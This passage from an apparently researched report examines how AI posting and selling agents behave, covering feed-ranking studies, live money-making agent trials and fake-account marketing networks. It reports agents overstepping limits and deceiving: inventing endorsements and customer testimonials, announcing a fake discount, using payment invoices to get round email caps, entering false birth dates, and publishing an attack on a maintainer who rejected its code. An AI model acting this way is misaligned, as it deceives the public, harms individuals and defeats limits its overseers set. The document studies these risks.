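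Facebook's change to its News Feed is a less encouraging example. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents from former employee Frances Haugen, that the company gave a post one point for a like, five for a reaction such as a heart or an angry face, and 30 for a substantial comment. Under this system, an infuriating post with 20 likes and five long, angry comments would score 170 points, compared with 100 for a pleasant post with 100 likes.

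According to the Journal, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that publishers' most divisive content was now spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list about things white people say, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing with each other, while articles on self-care and animals struggled. In Poland, one political party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even balance of positive and negative posts to 80% negative.

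These documents are a selection from a much larger body of research, and the Polish figure is the party's own estimate. There was no control group, and politics was getting angrier for other reasons. The documents are still the most relevant evidence here for a posting agent, because they describe people who watched their figures and changed what they wrote. BuzzFeed, a business that needed traffic, complained in effect that the metric was pushing it towards worse posts.

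A later change suggests that some of this damage was avoidable. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had cut the value of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Its data scientists then found that people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and that their activity did not fall.

### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter, now called X, to measure how much its ranking system itself promotes anger. Anecdotes from authors can't show this, since people may follow angry accounts anyway. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then rated all of these tweets in random order, without being told which list each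 came from.

The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the most recent ones, in standard deviations:

| What the participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship, political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side from the author's, political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the reader's own political opponents, political tweets | −0.17 |
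| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the typical ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the recent ones. The hostility rating counts tweets that attack the political side their author opposes, even when that is the reader's own side. GPT-4 labelled the same tweets with similar results, so the pattern probably doesn't depend on how participants read other people's emotions.

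Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked timeline, yet they barely preferred its tweets overall and liked its political tweets less. The researchers had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that a company wants its users to come back. People felt slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The researchers built a third timeline from the tweets that each person said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from political opponents. Asking people what they want may therefore make timelines less hostile but also reduce people's exposure to opposing views. The test was limited, though, because there were only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

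The audit is also limited because its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and because X has since changed its ranking. More importantly, the researchers left out advertisements, and the results don't show that the ranking favours misleading claims about products. For ordinary tweets, people slightly preferred the ranked selection. The harm was concentrated in political tweets, which have little in common with posts about water filters.

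### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Ranking clearly affects what people see, but the evidence that it changes what they think is much weaker. Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to switch more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes did not detectably change.

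In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu and colleagues similarly found that slanting recommendations hardly changed people's opinions on policy. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site they had built to resemble YouTube.

Two newer experiments on X did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Some users saw more posts hostile to the other party, and others saw fewer. Their feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, colder with more hostile posts and warmer with fewer. The shift was small, but the experiment was also very short.

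Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and became somewhat more conservative on several issues, such as the war in Ukraine. Users who moved the other way did not show the opposite changes. The researchers attribute this to users continuing to follow accounts that the ranked feed had led them to follow.

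That may explain much of the disagreement. The 2020 experiments switched the ranking off for people who had already used it for years, so they could have missed effects that persist without it. Critics also point out that Facebook had temporarily adjusted its ranking around the election to reduce misinformation, which would make the ordinary feed look better than usual. Even so, the effects on attitudes have been small wherever researchers have found them, and claims that feeds have transformed people's beliefs go well beyond this evidence.

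These results are only partly reassuring about sales. A seller only needs a small share of viewers to buy once, even if nobody's outlook changes, and none of these experiments measured purchases. If people keep following accounts that a feed once recommended, an agent that gains 10,000 followers with alarming posts could keep that audience after the platform stops promoting its account.

The experiments also don't measure how authors respond to a changed feed, as Milli and colleagues point out about the 2020 study. When researchers change the feeds of a few thousand users, political parties and publishers have no reason to write differently, because almost all of their readers still have the old feed. The shift that the Polish party described could not show up in such an experiment. It might not show up in the Twitter audit either, because the chronological tweets came from authors who had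 already spent years learning what gets engagement.

### When the feed and the agent reward the same thing

A feed can promote only what somebody has written, so if nobody has claimed that the jug removes lead, no ranking system can show that claim to a parent. A posting agent can write the missing post and rewrite it until it works. It also adapts faster than a publisher, because it needs only its performance figures. At BuzzFeed, people had to notice what was spreading and decide whether they were willing to write more of it, and Peretti objected.

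When the agent and the feed both favor posts that get clicks, their effects can also multiply. In the earlier example, the true and false posts about the jug each had 10,000 views, but a real feed would show the false post more often because it gets 1.5 times as many clicks per view. If the feed gives the false post 1.5 times as many views, it gets 2.25 times as many clicks in total. An agent that copies posts in proportion to total clicks would then make the false claim in 37% of its drafts after five rounds instead of ten.

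| What the agent counts | False post's advantage with equal views | False post's advantage with 1.5 times the views |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Same-day sales | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Kept sales | 0.9 | 1.35 |

The bottom row is worrying because even an agent that waits for the returns will learn to make the false claim when the feed promotes it. The false post ends up with 13.5 kept sales against the true post's 10, and after ten rounds the claim will appear in about 17% of drafts. With equal views, counting kept sales was enough to make the claim die out, and it would appear in only 0.35% of drafts after ten rounds. The size of the feed's response is invented, but one would expect the same direction from any feed that promotes posts people click on. A simple remedy is to count kept sales per view instead of the total. This cancels the feed's contribution, but it doesn't help with buyers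 who never discover that the claim is false.

Replies give the agent another advantage. Twitter's ranking in 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement and combined them into a score:

score = Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted probability of each kind of engagement and *w<sub>i</sub>* is its weight. In the code that the company published that spring, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the author then engaged with 75. One answered reply was therefore worth as much as 150 likes. Most companies can't answer everybody who argues with them, but a posting agent can do it within seconds at any hour. Even if it was only trying to reach more buyers, it could learn from this to start arguments.

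The same code gave a user's report a weight of −369, enough to cancel about five answered replies. This penalty should work well against obvious spam, but it will do less against the lead claim, since a parent who believes it has no reason to report it.

The two metrics can also conflict. A sales post usually sends people to a shop outside the platform, while the platform's owner wants them to stay. Anger at a political party brings comments but doesn't sell many jugs, so an agent judged by sales should learn to avoid most of the hostility that Milli and colleagues found. The posts to watch for are those that increase both engagement and sales, such as one that accuses the city council of poisoning children through the tap water and links to the jug.

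## Reports from live trials of money-making agents

Since 2025 several groups have given AI agents real shops, bank accounts and email addresses and told them to make money. Reports of these trials can show that an agent does something outside a simulation, but not how often it would happen, because each report covers only a few agents and people are more likely to write up a strange result than a dull one. Most of these agents could also do much more than post, so what they did with words alone matters most here.

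### A shop contest with no advertising budget

The closest case to a posting agent comes from AI Village, a project by the nonprofit Sage. It gives several AI agents their own computers and internet access, sets them an open-ended goal and lets the public watch. In late June 2025 the organisers told four agents to each open an online shop and compete to make the most profit. The agents designed T-shirts and stickers for Printful, which prints items to order. A week later the organisers clarified that there was no advertising budget, so the agents had to find buyers mainly by writing.

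Claude Opus 4 wrote the most. According to AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, the project's summary of the contest, Opus found Telegraph, a site that publishes articles instantly without verifying an email address, and posted more than 25 articles there. One was headlined "9 Orders in ONE HOUR! Mystery Discount Creating FRENZY (Could End ANY Second!)". Opus claimed that customers were somehow getting 38.5% off. A rival, OpenAI's o3, went through Opus's checkout, found no discount and published an article saying so. Opus then treated the exposure as part of the mystery.

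Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that summary, and some of it is wrong. It credits Opus with 40 orders and o3 with none, and claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro never managed to list a product. The organiser checked the Printful accounts himself, and AI Digest's *Holiday* reproduces his results:

| Agent | Orders | Revenue | Profit | Profit per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | $564 | $126 | $5.25 |
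| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8 | $198 | $68 | $8.50 |
| o3 | 8 | $111 | $39 | $4.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | $106 | $22 | $5.50 |

The summary also dates o3's test of the discount to three days after the contest ended. *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, an account by Gemini 2.5 Pro that human editors annotated and corrected, dates the test to two days before the end.

The agents themselves seem to have caused the errors in their order counts. The organiser thought that Opus had misread its dashboard, and that o3 and Gemini had probably not checked theirs lately. Opus was working from a sales figure two-thirds too high, which is a serious weakness in an agent that is supposed to learn from its results. The miscounts also make some of the false claims harder to judge, because an agent that counts 40 orders when it has 24 can announce a nonexistent rush in good faith. The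 discount is harder to excuse, because Opus could have tested its own checkout, as o3 did.

It isn't clear that the articles sold many shirts. According to the summary, Reddit's filters removed every post o3 attempted, yet o3 got eight orders. Gemini got four while working on the assumption that its shop was deserted. Some buyers were probably people who enjoyed watching the project. One of them bought a shirt that was too small to wear, since the shop offered only extra-small, and this looks more like support for the experiment than a response to a headline. Opus sold three times as much as any other agent, and its articles may have helped, but it also opened its shop earlier than o3 and Gemini.

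The extra-small shirt is a small example of the problem with same-day sales, since a shirt adds the same profit that day whether or not it fits its buyer. The agents had misunderstood Printful's form and offered most of their T-shirts in a single size. They didn't notice until users told them after the contest.

Viewers also influenced the agents. Early in the contest, they filled the project's group chat with invented market news, including a boom in Japanese bear merchandise. Gemini dropped its planned design, a neural network blooming like a flower, and drew a bear, calling it the only logical response to demand. Another viewer suggested that Opus adopt a "dark overlord" persona, and it wrote in that style for days until the organiser asked it to stop. These jokes were harmless, but a posting agent also reads what strangers write to it, so a rival of the jug seller could send it a few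 dozen replies asking whether the jug removes lead. The agent might then decide to write about lead.

### Invented endorsements

A few months later, four Claude models in the same project tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks in 2025, Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*. Most of the emails contained errors or made-up information. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anybody.

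The charity emails promoted a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and it declined the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed the charity had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents this was "social proof". The agents then exaggerated Heifer's response more with each email. Sonnet wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it, and Claude Opus 4.1 eventually described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

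The games journalists received similar made-up claims about a word puzzle. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using it in class, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials from such teachers. Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet invented some user numbers, its only reasoning was "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". It had apparently identified the type of claim a promotional email needs and then made up the details. The false claims mostly appealed to authority and popularity, the two kinds of appeal that worked best in Meguellati and colleagues' advertising experiment.

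Most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first and began making false claims after about five to ten. They had no sales feedback rewarding those claims, and almost nobody replied, so this kind of drift doesn't require the selection described in the jug example. It can happen because an agent reads its own or other agents' earlier exaggerations and builds on them. An agent that also sees which claims sell would have both problems.

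The people running AI Village ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each and never found an agent that wrote down an intention to lie. Li and colleagues' judge likewise found no stated intention to mislead behind false claims in emails between vending agents. In Opus 4.1's case, somebody could have caught the problem by reading the agent's memory file, which contained both the refusal and the claim of social proof. The agent carried on with both.

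It is unclear how often other models would make up claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven emails, all truthful. GPT-5 also wrote seven, with the same kinds of made-up claims as the Claude models' emails. The 300 emails were not independent tests, because the four agents were passing claims to one another.

Even an accurate message can be unwelcome. On Christmas Day 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, whose goal that day was to perform random acts of kindness, found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, and emailed to thank him for his work. Pike responded with a furious public post. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from the project's logs. It argues that nobody should let agents send unsolicited email to real people without human review, and that errors were never the main problem.

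The organisers then instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails. Willison at first thought this was a poor substitute for taking away their email accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could sign up for a new one. An agent that can only post is easier to restrain, because it has no browser it could use to get around a block.

### A fundraiser under stricter rules

AI Village's first goal, in spring 2025, was to raise money for charity. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that the agents collected $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful promotion, mainly on Twitter. Reddit suspended OpenAI's o1 for being a bot.

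In 2026 newer and more capable agents tried again, raising $510 from 17 donors for Doctors Without Borders. They now needed permission before any unsolicited outreach to humans. In *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, a post asking for donations, gemini-3-1-pro (2026) said that the agents had submitted several requests and were waiting for answers. The agents raised about $1,500 less than in the earlier attempt, but that doesn't by itself show that the rule reduced donations or that spam increases them.

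The evidence for that is weak. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) attributes the drop mainly to fewer people following the project. Viewers could no longer talk to the agents in the chat, and an AI fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty. The AI-written summary in AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase* lists slow approvals as an obstacle and mentions a fault that lost a whole day's requests. So the rule may have reduced donations, but the models, the audience and the chat had all changed as well. There were also only 17 donors, giving $30 each on average, so one generous donor more or less would have changed the total noticeably.

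The agents did most of their promotion on sites for other AI agents, where nobody stopped them. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site with 37 writers, Opus posted 187,270 of the 187,460 comments, or 99.9%. Perhaps no human had to read them. But on a forum about drinking water, an agent with only permission to comment would have buried everyone else's conversation by posting that much.

### A month of advertisements

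In January 2026 Giorgio Liapakis, who runs an AI consultancy, gave an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code about $1,500 and control of a Meta advertising account. The agent had to find subscribers for a newsletter about AI and marketing, ideally for less than $2.50 each. Liapakis writes in *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month* that the agent started a new session each day, in which it read its old logs, fetched the latest figures, chose which ads to make, pause or expand, and wrote down its reasons. This closely resembles the posting cycle, except that the agent bought advertising space.

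After 31 days the agent had spent $1,493 on 243 leads (people who signed up), or $6.14 each. At the target price, the same money would have bought almost 600. The agent tried about 50 versions of its ads and kept returning to rough whiteboard and notebook sketches, which did better than polished designs. One whiteboard ad brought the cost per lead down to $1.29 on the twelfth day.

Liapakis wanted professional growth marketers to sign up, but many of the signups were cleaning companies and recruitment agencies. From the first day, the agent had tools that could show who was signing up, but it did not use them until day 16. Liapakis says he had to force it to, so the trial was a little less hands-off than its title suggests. Afterwards, the agent wrote itself a rule that an ad was too general if the owner of a local pizza shop would understand it and want to click on it.

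Liapakis then changed the sign-up form to accept only work email addresses. The cost per lead rose above $50, and he withdrew the change after a few days. He calls this the experiment's worst drop in performance and attributes it to human interference. He may be right, since real marketers also use private addresses. But cost per lead counts all sign-ups, suitable or not, so part of the increase may have come from turning away people he didn't want. He doesn't give the cost per suitable reader, which would have been more informative.

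He doesn't report any false claims in the ads. This was one agent promoting a free newsletter, which gave it little reason to lie, but the trial shows that an agent can optimize for the wrong metric for two weeks without being dishonest.

### Saul and its successors

The research company Bottleneck Labs built an agent called Saul on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and put it in charge of GutCheck, a real diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. The company gave Saul an unlocked computer, an email account and $350, and let it run for 24 hours. According to Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, Saul finished with $250.50 and no new revenue, and the app's users rose from 61 to 66.

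Bottleneck summarises the instruction as "Grow this business as much as possible, now." *GPT-5.6当老板* (褚杏娟, 2026) gives the full version in Chinese, which is more threatening. In that version, the run is the company's final assessment, the company will close permanently unless revenue and users have grown significantly, and any unspent money will count for nothing. A prompt like this is likely to encourage short-sighted behaviour, so Saul is better evidence of how an agent behaves under extreme pressure than of what an ordinary seller should expect.

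Saul spent most of the day looking for somewhere to promote the app. Technical barriers kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from buying ads. It then set up a $99.50 campaign on a service that supplies paid testers, asked for 50 of them, and gave them an incentive to buy the app, so in effect it planned to pay its own customers. It also sent many emails to people who had tested the app, and changed the price six times in the final 12 hours, ending at zero.

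A posting agent couldn't have paid for testers, but it could have politely asked the founder of a patients' forum for permission to mention the app there, as Saul did. The founder agreed, and when the forum's software blocked Saul, he agreed to post on its behalf. People often help when asked, so an agent that can only write may still get others to do things for it.

Bottleneck Labs repeated the experiment with seven models, giving each 72 hours and $300. This time the instruction was simply to make as much money as possible, which weakens the argument that Saul's prompt was to blame. *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports 2,797 emails, 11 genuine website visitors and no revenue, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself.

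The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold reports on the quality of public software projects. When email providers limited how much it could send, it used the payment company Stripe, which emails customers when they are invoiced, to send strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck found that the agent had considered whether this was too aggressive, then called it "a legitimate sales action". Another agent, on xAI's Grok 4.5, collected the addresses of people looking for work on the forum Hacker News and offered to rewrite their CVs. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Bottleneck stopped the agents and voided the invoices.

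The Qwen agent also persuaded a developer to post about its service on X in exchange for a free report. His post called the service useful and did not mention the exchange. Bottleneck counts this as a positive result, but for readers it was a hidden advertisement from a real person. A posting agent could probably copy this more easily than anything else the seven agents did, since it would only need to make the offer in a reply.

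### Fifteen businesses that were not allowed to spam

Newer models had another chance in a trial by Andon Labs, which also runs the vending simulations. Three models each started five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money, according to the figures in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*:

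| Model | Sales across five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes a trial that ranked models by profit. Astra won without selling anything, because doing nothing was the best way to increase profit over such a short period. It spent little on advertising and interpreted a rule about delivering within 24 hours so strictly that it turned paying customers away.

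All 12 sales came through Google Ads, which a posting agent cannot buy. This suggests that reaching people was the limiting factor in these trials, since even the Village's most successful shop may have relied on an existing audience. But the result doesn't prove that posts are useless, because three days is too short for a new account to build a following. In simulated vending businesses, by contrast, recent models turned $500 into $9,000 or more while deceiving their suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

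The models also differed in honesty. Neon twice entered invented dates of birth on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false date of birth. It was the only model that sold steadily, and it sold more than Neon, but five businesses per model is too few to say that honesty and sales go together.

The ban on cold outreach probably cost these businesses little, since Bottleneck's agents had no such ban and sent almost 2,800 emails without earning anything from a customer. This is mildly reassuring for sellers who want to forbid spam, but less so for everyone else, because failure did not make every agent stop. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent tried something else after 20 unanswered messages. The Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5 agents reached their email limits and then used invoices to keep contacting people until Bottleneck halted them.

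### Truth Terminal and its followers

Truth Terminal, an AI-run account that Andy Ayrey started on X in 2024, is the usual counterexample, because people associate it with a cryptocurrency that was briefly worth more than $1 billion. The account posted about a crude internet joke that it treated as a religion. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after an exchange with it. In October 2024, a stranger created a coin based on the joke. The account endorsed the coin, and traders drove up the price over the following weeks.

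The agent only wrote posts, including the endorsement. Other people created the coin and bought it, many presumably because they expected to resell it at a higher price. People don't buy water filter jugs for that reason, so the case is weak evidence of how well an agent could sell them. It does show that an account that can only post can be involved in very large movements of money when its readers could gain by acting on its posts.

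### A public attack on one person

Unlike the agents described so far, MJ Rathbun had to deal with a determined critic, early in 2026. It was not selling anything, but contributed code to scientific software projects and blogged about its work. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, rejected one of its changes. The agent researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him, apparently to shame him into accepting its code.

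The agent's anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh, who published the operator's account in a follow-up on his blog, The Shamblog (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. The operator had mostly supervised the agent through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported that somebody had mentioned it, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". Many small businesses would probably be tempted to run a marketing account the same way.

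The file that defined the agent's personality contained nothing obviously malicious. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down when it was right. It also included an instruction not to be an asshole, which evidently had no effect. The agent could edit this file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. If the agent added them, its personality drifted without a sales metric or any retraining.

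Shambaugh considers it 75% likely that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own. He gives a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. He supports the first explanation by citing 59 hours of continuous activity and long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have written them. However, the operator is anonymous and could have invented the whole account, including the personality file. These are one victim's estimates, though he presents the evidence against his view fairly.

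Which explanation is right makes little difference to somebody in Shambaugh's position. The attack needed only a public place to write and some information about its target that was already online, and a jug seller's agent has both. If a chemist replied to the claim about lead by asking for test results, the agent could present itself as the injured party and publish a long, confident post about the chemist's motives. Optimizing for sales might even encourage this, because an argument attracts attention and a discredited critic deters fewer buyers.

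Nobody knows how likely that is. The trials described above cover 28 selling agents, counting each of Andon Labs' businesses separately. Even if every one of them had treated its critics politely, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, since

(1 − 0.10)<sup>28</sup> ≈ 0.05

so a clean record would occur by luck about one time in 20. That calculation also treats the agents as independent, though many ran on the same model, and most of them worked for only a few days and reached so few people that they may never have met a critic at all.

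## Networks of fake accounts used to promote products

The selling agents in those trials mostly worked under one name each, but a seller whose agent works well can use it to run a hundred accounts. If the accounts hide that the same company runs them, readers will mistake its advertising for the opinions of many different people.

### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Meta calls this coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It has used the term since at least 31 July 2018, when Facebook (2018) announced that it was shutting down 32 pages and accounts for it. That December Gleicher (2018), the company's head of cybersecurity policy, explained the term in a video and listed earlier removals. These included 559 pages and 251 accounts removed for breaking Facebook's rules against "spam and coordinated inauthentic behavior", so the company already distinguished such behaviour from spam.

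Facebook's *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021) defined coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a coordinated effort to manipulate public debate, with fake accounts at its centre. A network selling water filters would probably not have met that definition. The company, now called Meta, later dropped the reference to public debate, and the rule now applies whatever the accounts post about. The current version of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* first defines a broader offence, deception by a network of fake accounts or pages under the same control. The deception counts as coordinated inauthentic behaviour when it is particularly sophisticated, depends on false identities, and involves active efforts to avoid detection or appear authentic.

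A simpler working definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour is several accounts that work together while hiding who runs them or that they are connected. If the jug seller's official account posts the same advertisement 200 times a day, that is spam, but readers can see who is responsible. If the agent runs a single account as "Dana, mum of two", it deceives readers about who is talking, but it is not coordinating several accounts. If it runs Dana and 30 other invented parents who recommend the jug in one another's threads, that is coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Ten openly branded accounts, one for each country where the seller operates, are none of these things.

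### Why more accounts bring more sales

An agent with internet access can open accounts by itself. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so to pressure a software maintainer in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute. If an agent can only post, its owner decides whether to open more accounts, and an owner who tracks sales has good reasons to keep adding them.

Networks of fake accounts can reach many people cheaply. New York Magazine's *Your Feed Is the Product of a Stealth Marketing Campaign* (2026) describes "clipping", in which agencies cut songs, films or interviews into short videos and post them through many ordinary-looking accounts. Clients pay roughly $1 per thousand views, while an official TikTok ad, labelled as sponsored, can cost ten times as much. At the honest jug post's rate of 10 sales per 10,000 views, $10 of clipping would sell $300 worth of jugs. Most clips get few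 views, but using more accounts raises the chance that one takes off. If one post in 100 does, a network of 100 accounts that each post daily will have at least one hit on about 63% of days.

Recommendations from separate accounts look like independent evidence. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 20% chance that a jug is worth buying, and that a customer with no connection to the seller is twice as likely to recommend a good jug as a bad one. Each recommendation then doubles the odds, so five of them raise the odds from 1:4 to 8:1, or a probability of about 89%. If the seller posted all five and would have done so whether or not the jug was good, the probability should have stayed at 20%.

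Marketers openly sell this effect. Jesse Coren, a co-founder of the music promotion agency Chaotic Good Projects, told Billboard that the first comment most people see about an album becomes their opinion of it, even before they have heard all of it. He was advertising a service, and the company later played down what it does, so his claim is better evidence of what clients pay for than of how well it works.

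A network also survives bans better. Take the earlier example of an account with a one-in-three chance of lasting another month. An owner with 20 such accounts would lose all of them in a month with a probability of

(2/3)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,300, and would keep almost seven on average. But this assumes that the platform catches each account separately. Joe Lim, who ran a clipping company called Floodify, told New York Magazine that it had 65,000 dummy accounts at its peak. It once posted the same video to 7,000 accounts by accident, and lost them all. A seller therefore has a reason to make the accounts look unrelated, and a language model makes that easier because it can write something different for each one. Bans can then push a network towards better disguises.

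### Doublespeed

The San Francisco start-up Doublespeed, founded in 2025, raised $1 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). a16z's profile of the company, *Doublespeed*, describes "social agents" that learn from every interaction and drive conversions. According to the profile, one person can do the work of a 30-person team of creators at a tenth of the cost. The product is essentially a posting agent run across many accounts.

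In October 2025, 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reported that the startup offered clients control of thousands of accounts at once. AI generated the accounts and posts, and a person did the last 5% of the work. The accounts ran on real phones so that platforms would mistake their activity for that of ordinary users. Futurism's *Spam as Service* reported prices from $1,500 to $7,500 a month. At the lowest price, the jug seller would need to sell 50 jugs a month to cover the fee.

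An anonymous hacker soon revealed how clients were using Doublespeed. The hacker reported a security weakness to the company on 31 October and still had access when 404 Media published the story in December. The hacker could control about 1,100 phones and supplied a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts. Around 200 of them were promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were advertisements. The rest may have advertised something earlier, or Doublespeed may have been "warming up" new accounts, its term for making them look genuine before using them to advertise.

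The products included language apps, dating apps, a Bible app, supplements and a massager. An account in the name of Chloe Davis posted almost 200 slideshows of an AI-generated middle-aged woman talking about her physical ailments and how she dealt with them. Each slideshow ended with a picture of somebody using a massage roller from the company Vibit. Another account showed a supposed student at the University of California, Los Angeles, who called the supplements industry a scam while promoting a supplement.

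These posts can mislead even if every statement about the product is accurate. The roller may work, but Chloe Davis's experience is not evidence that it does, because she is an invented customer whom no product file describes. A made-up patient is especially likely to influence people who are in pain, and is no harder for the seller to invent than a made-up student.

After 404 Media asked about the accounts it had found, TikTok labelled them as AI-generated. Viewers can learn from the label that the woman is not real, but not that somebody is selling to them. No regulator seems to have taken public action against Doublespeed as of December 2026.

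404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reports that a hacker later got into one of the company's systems again and tried to make the accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist". The memes were a prank, but a thief with similar access could promote a fake investment to an audience that had come to trust the accounts over months of supplement marketing. One security failure can expose every account in a network at once.

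Doublespeed has also been less autonomous than it advertised. Gizmodo's *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism*, citing a 2026 New York Magazine profile, reports that the accounts still needed human input. The company claimed to have a waiting list of about 6,000 businesses. The hack is therefore good evidence that sellers will pay for networks of invented customers, but weaker evidence of what unsupervised agents do.

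### What AI adds to an old trade

Astral, another start-up, advertised an agent closer to full autonomy. heise online's *Astral* describes a promotional video in which the agent opens Reddit in a browser, finds a suitable forum and writes a marketing post meant to sound completely human. Apparently, nobody has to approve the post. The product was still in a closed test, and a promotional video cannot show whether the agent's posts stayed up or sold anything.

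People can run such networks without AI. Indicator, an investigative publication, found dozens of accounts on TikTok and Instagram on which students praised Jenni, an AI study app. The campaign promised its recruits cash bonuses for videos that went viral, and at least one recruit appeared to be in high school. None of the videos Indicator reviewed disclosed the payment, and more than a third of the profiles did not mention Jenni.

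One of these accounts posted more than 100 versions of the same advice. One video warned students that an Oxford comma or an em dash "WILL get you expelled", because professors would take it as a sign of ChatGPT, and recommended Jenni as a proper alternative. The video uses fear of expulsion the way the baby-bottle post used fear of a sick child. Its writer was working for a bonus tied to views, so a seller can get frightening and false posts without any machine learning, by paying people based on a metric.

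Promotional networks can operate at scale and conceal their purpose without AI. The company behind Jenni also ran accounts that showed staged arguments between students and professors, played by actors and employees. One had more than 8 million views. If Lim's figures are right, Floodify's network was more than 100 times the size of the list from the Doublespeed hack. Much of the clipping business relies on freelancers who cut up existing videos.

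AI mainly makes it cheaper to produce new material, and so to find out what sells. 凤凰网科技's *社交媒体带货博主注意了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, says that some brands use AI to turn a successful TikTok Shop video into many similar versions, while others produce hundreds of AI posts a month. In some of the AI videos, a character with a pressure washer or a pet brush finishes cleaning within seconds, which is physically impossible and amounts to a false product claim made entirely through images. An executive at one agency described testing ideas with AI and then giving the successful ones to human creators, who usually do better with them. Under that arrangement, most viewers see the posts made by people.

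With AI, a campaign also involves fewer people who might object. A student asked to read out a script can refuse, or tell a reporter about the campaign afterwards. If a company uses AI to invent a hundred customers instead, only a few employees need to know.

### The removal of 42,000 accounts from X

In July 2026 X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collected posts about the removal by Nikita Bier, X's head of product. Bier wrote that most of the accounts had been posting generic commentary about AI. Their owners wanted to build a following and then get offers from AI companies to promote products.

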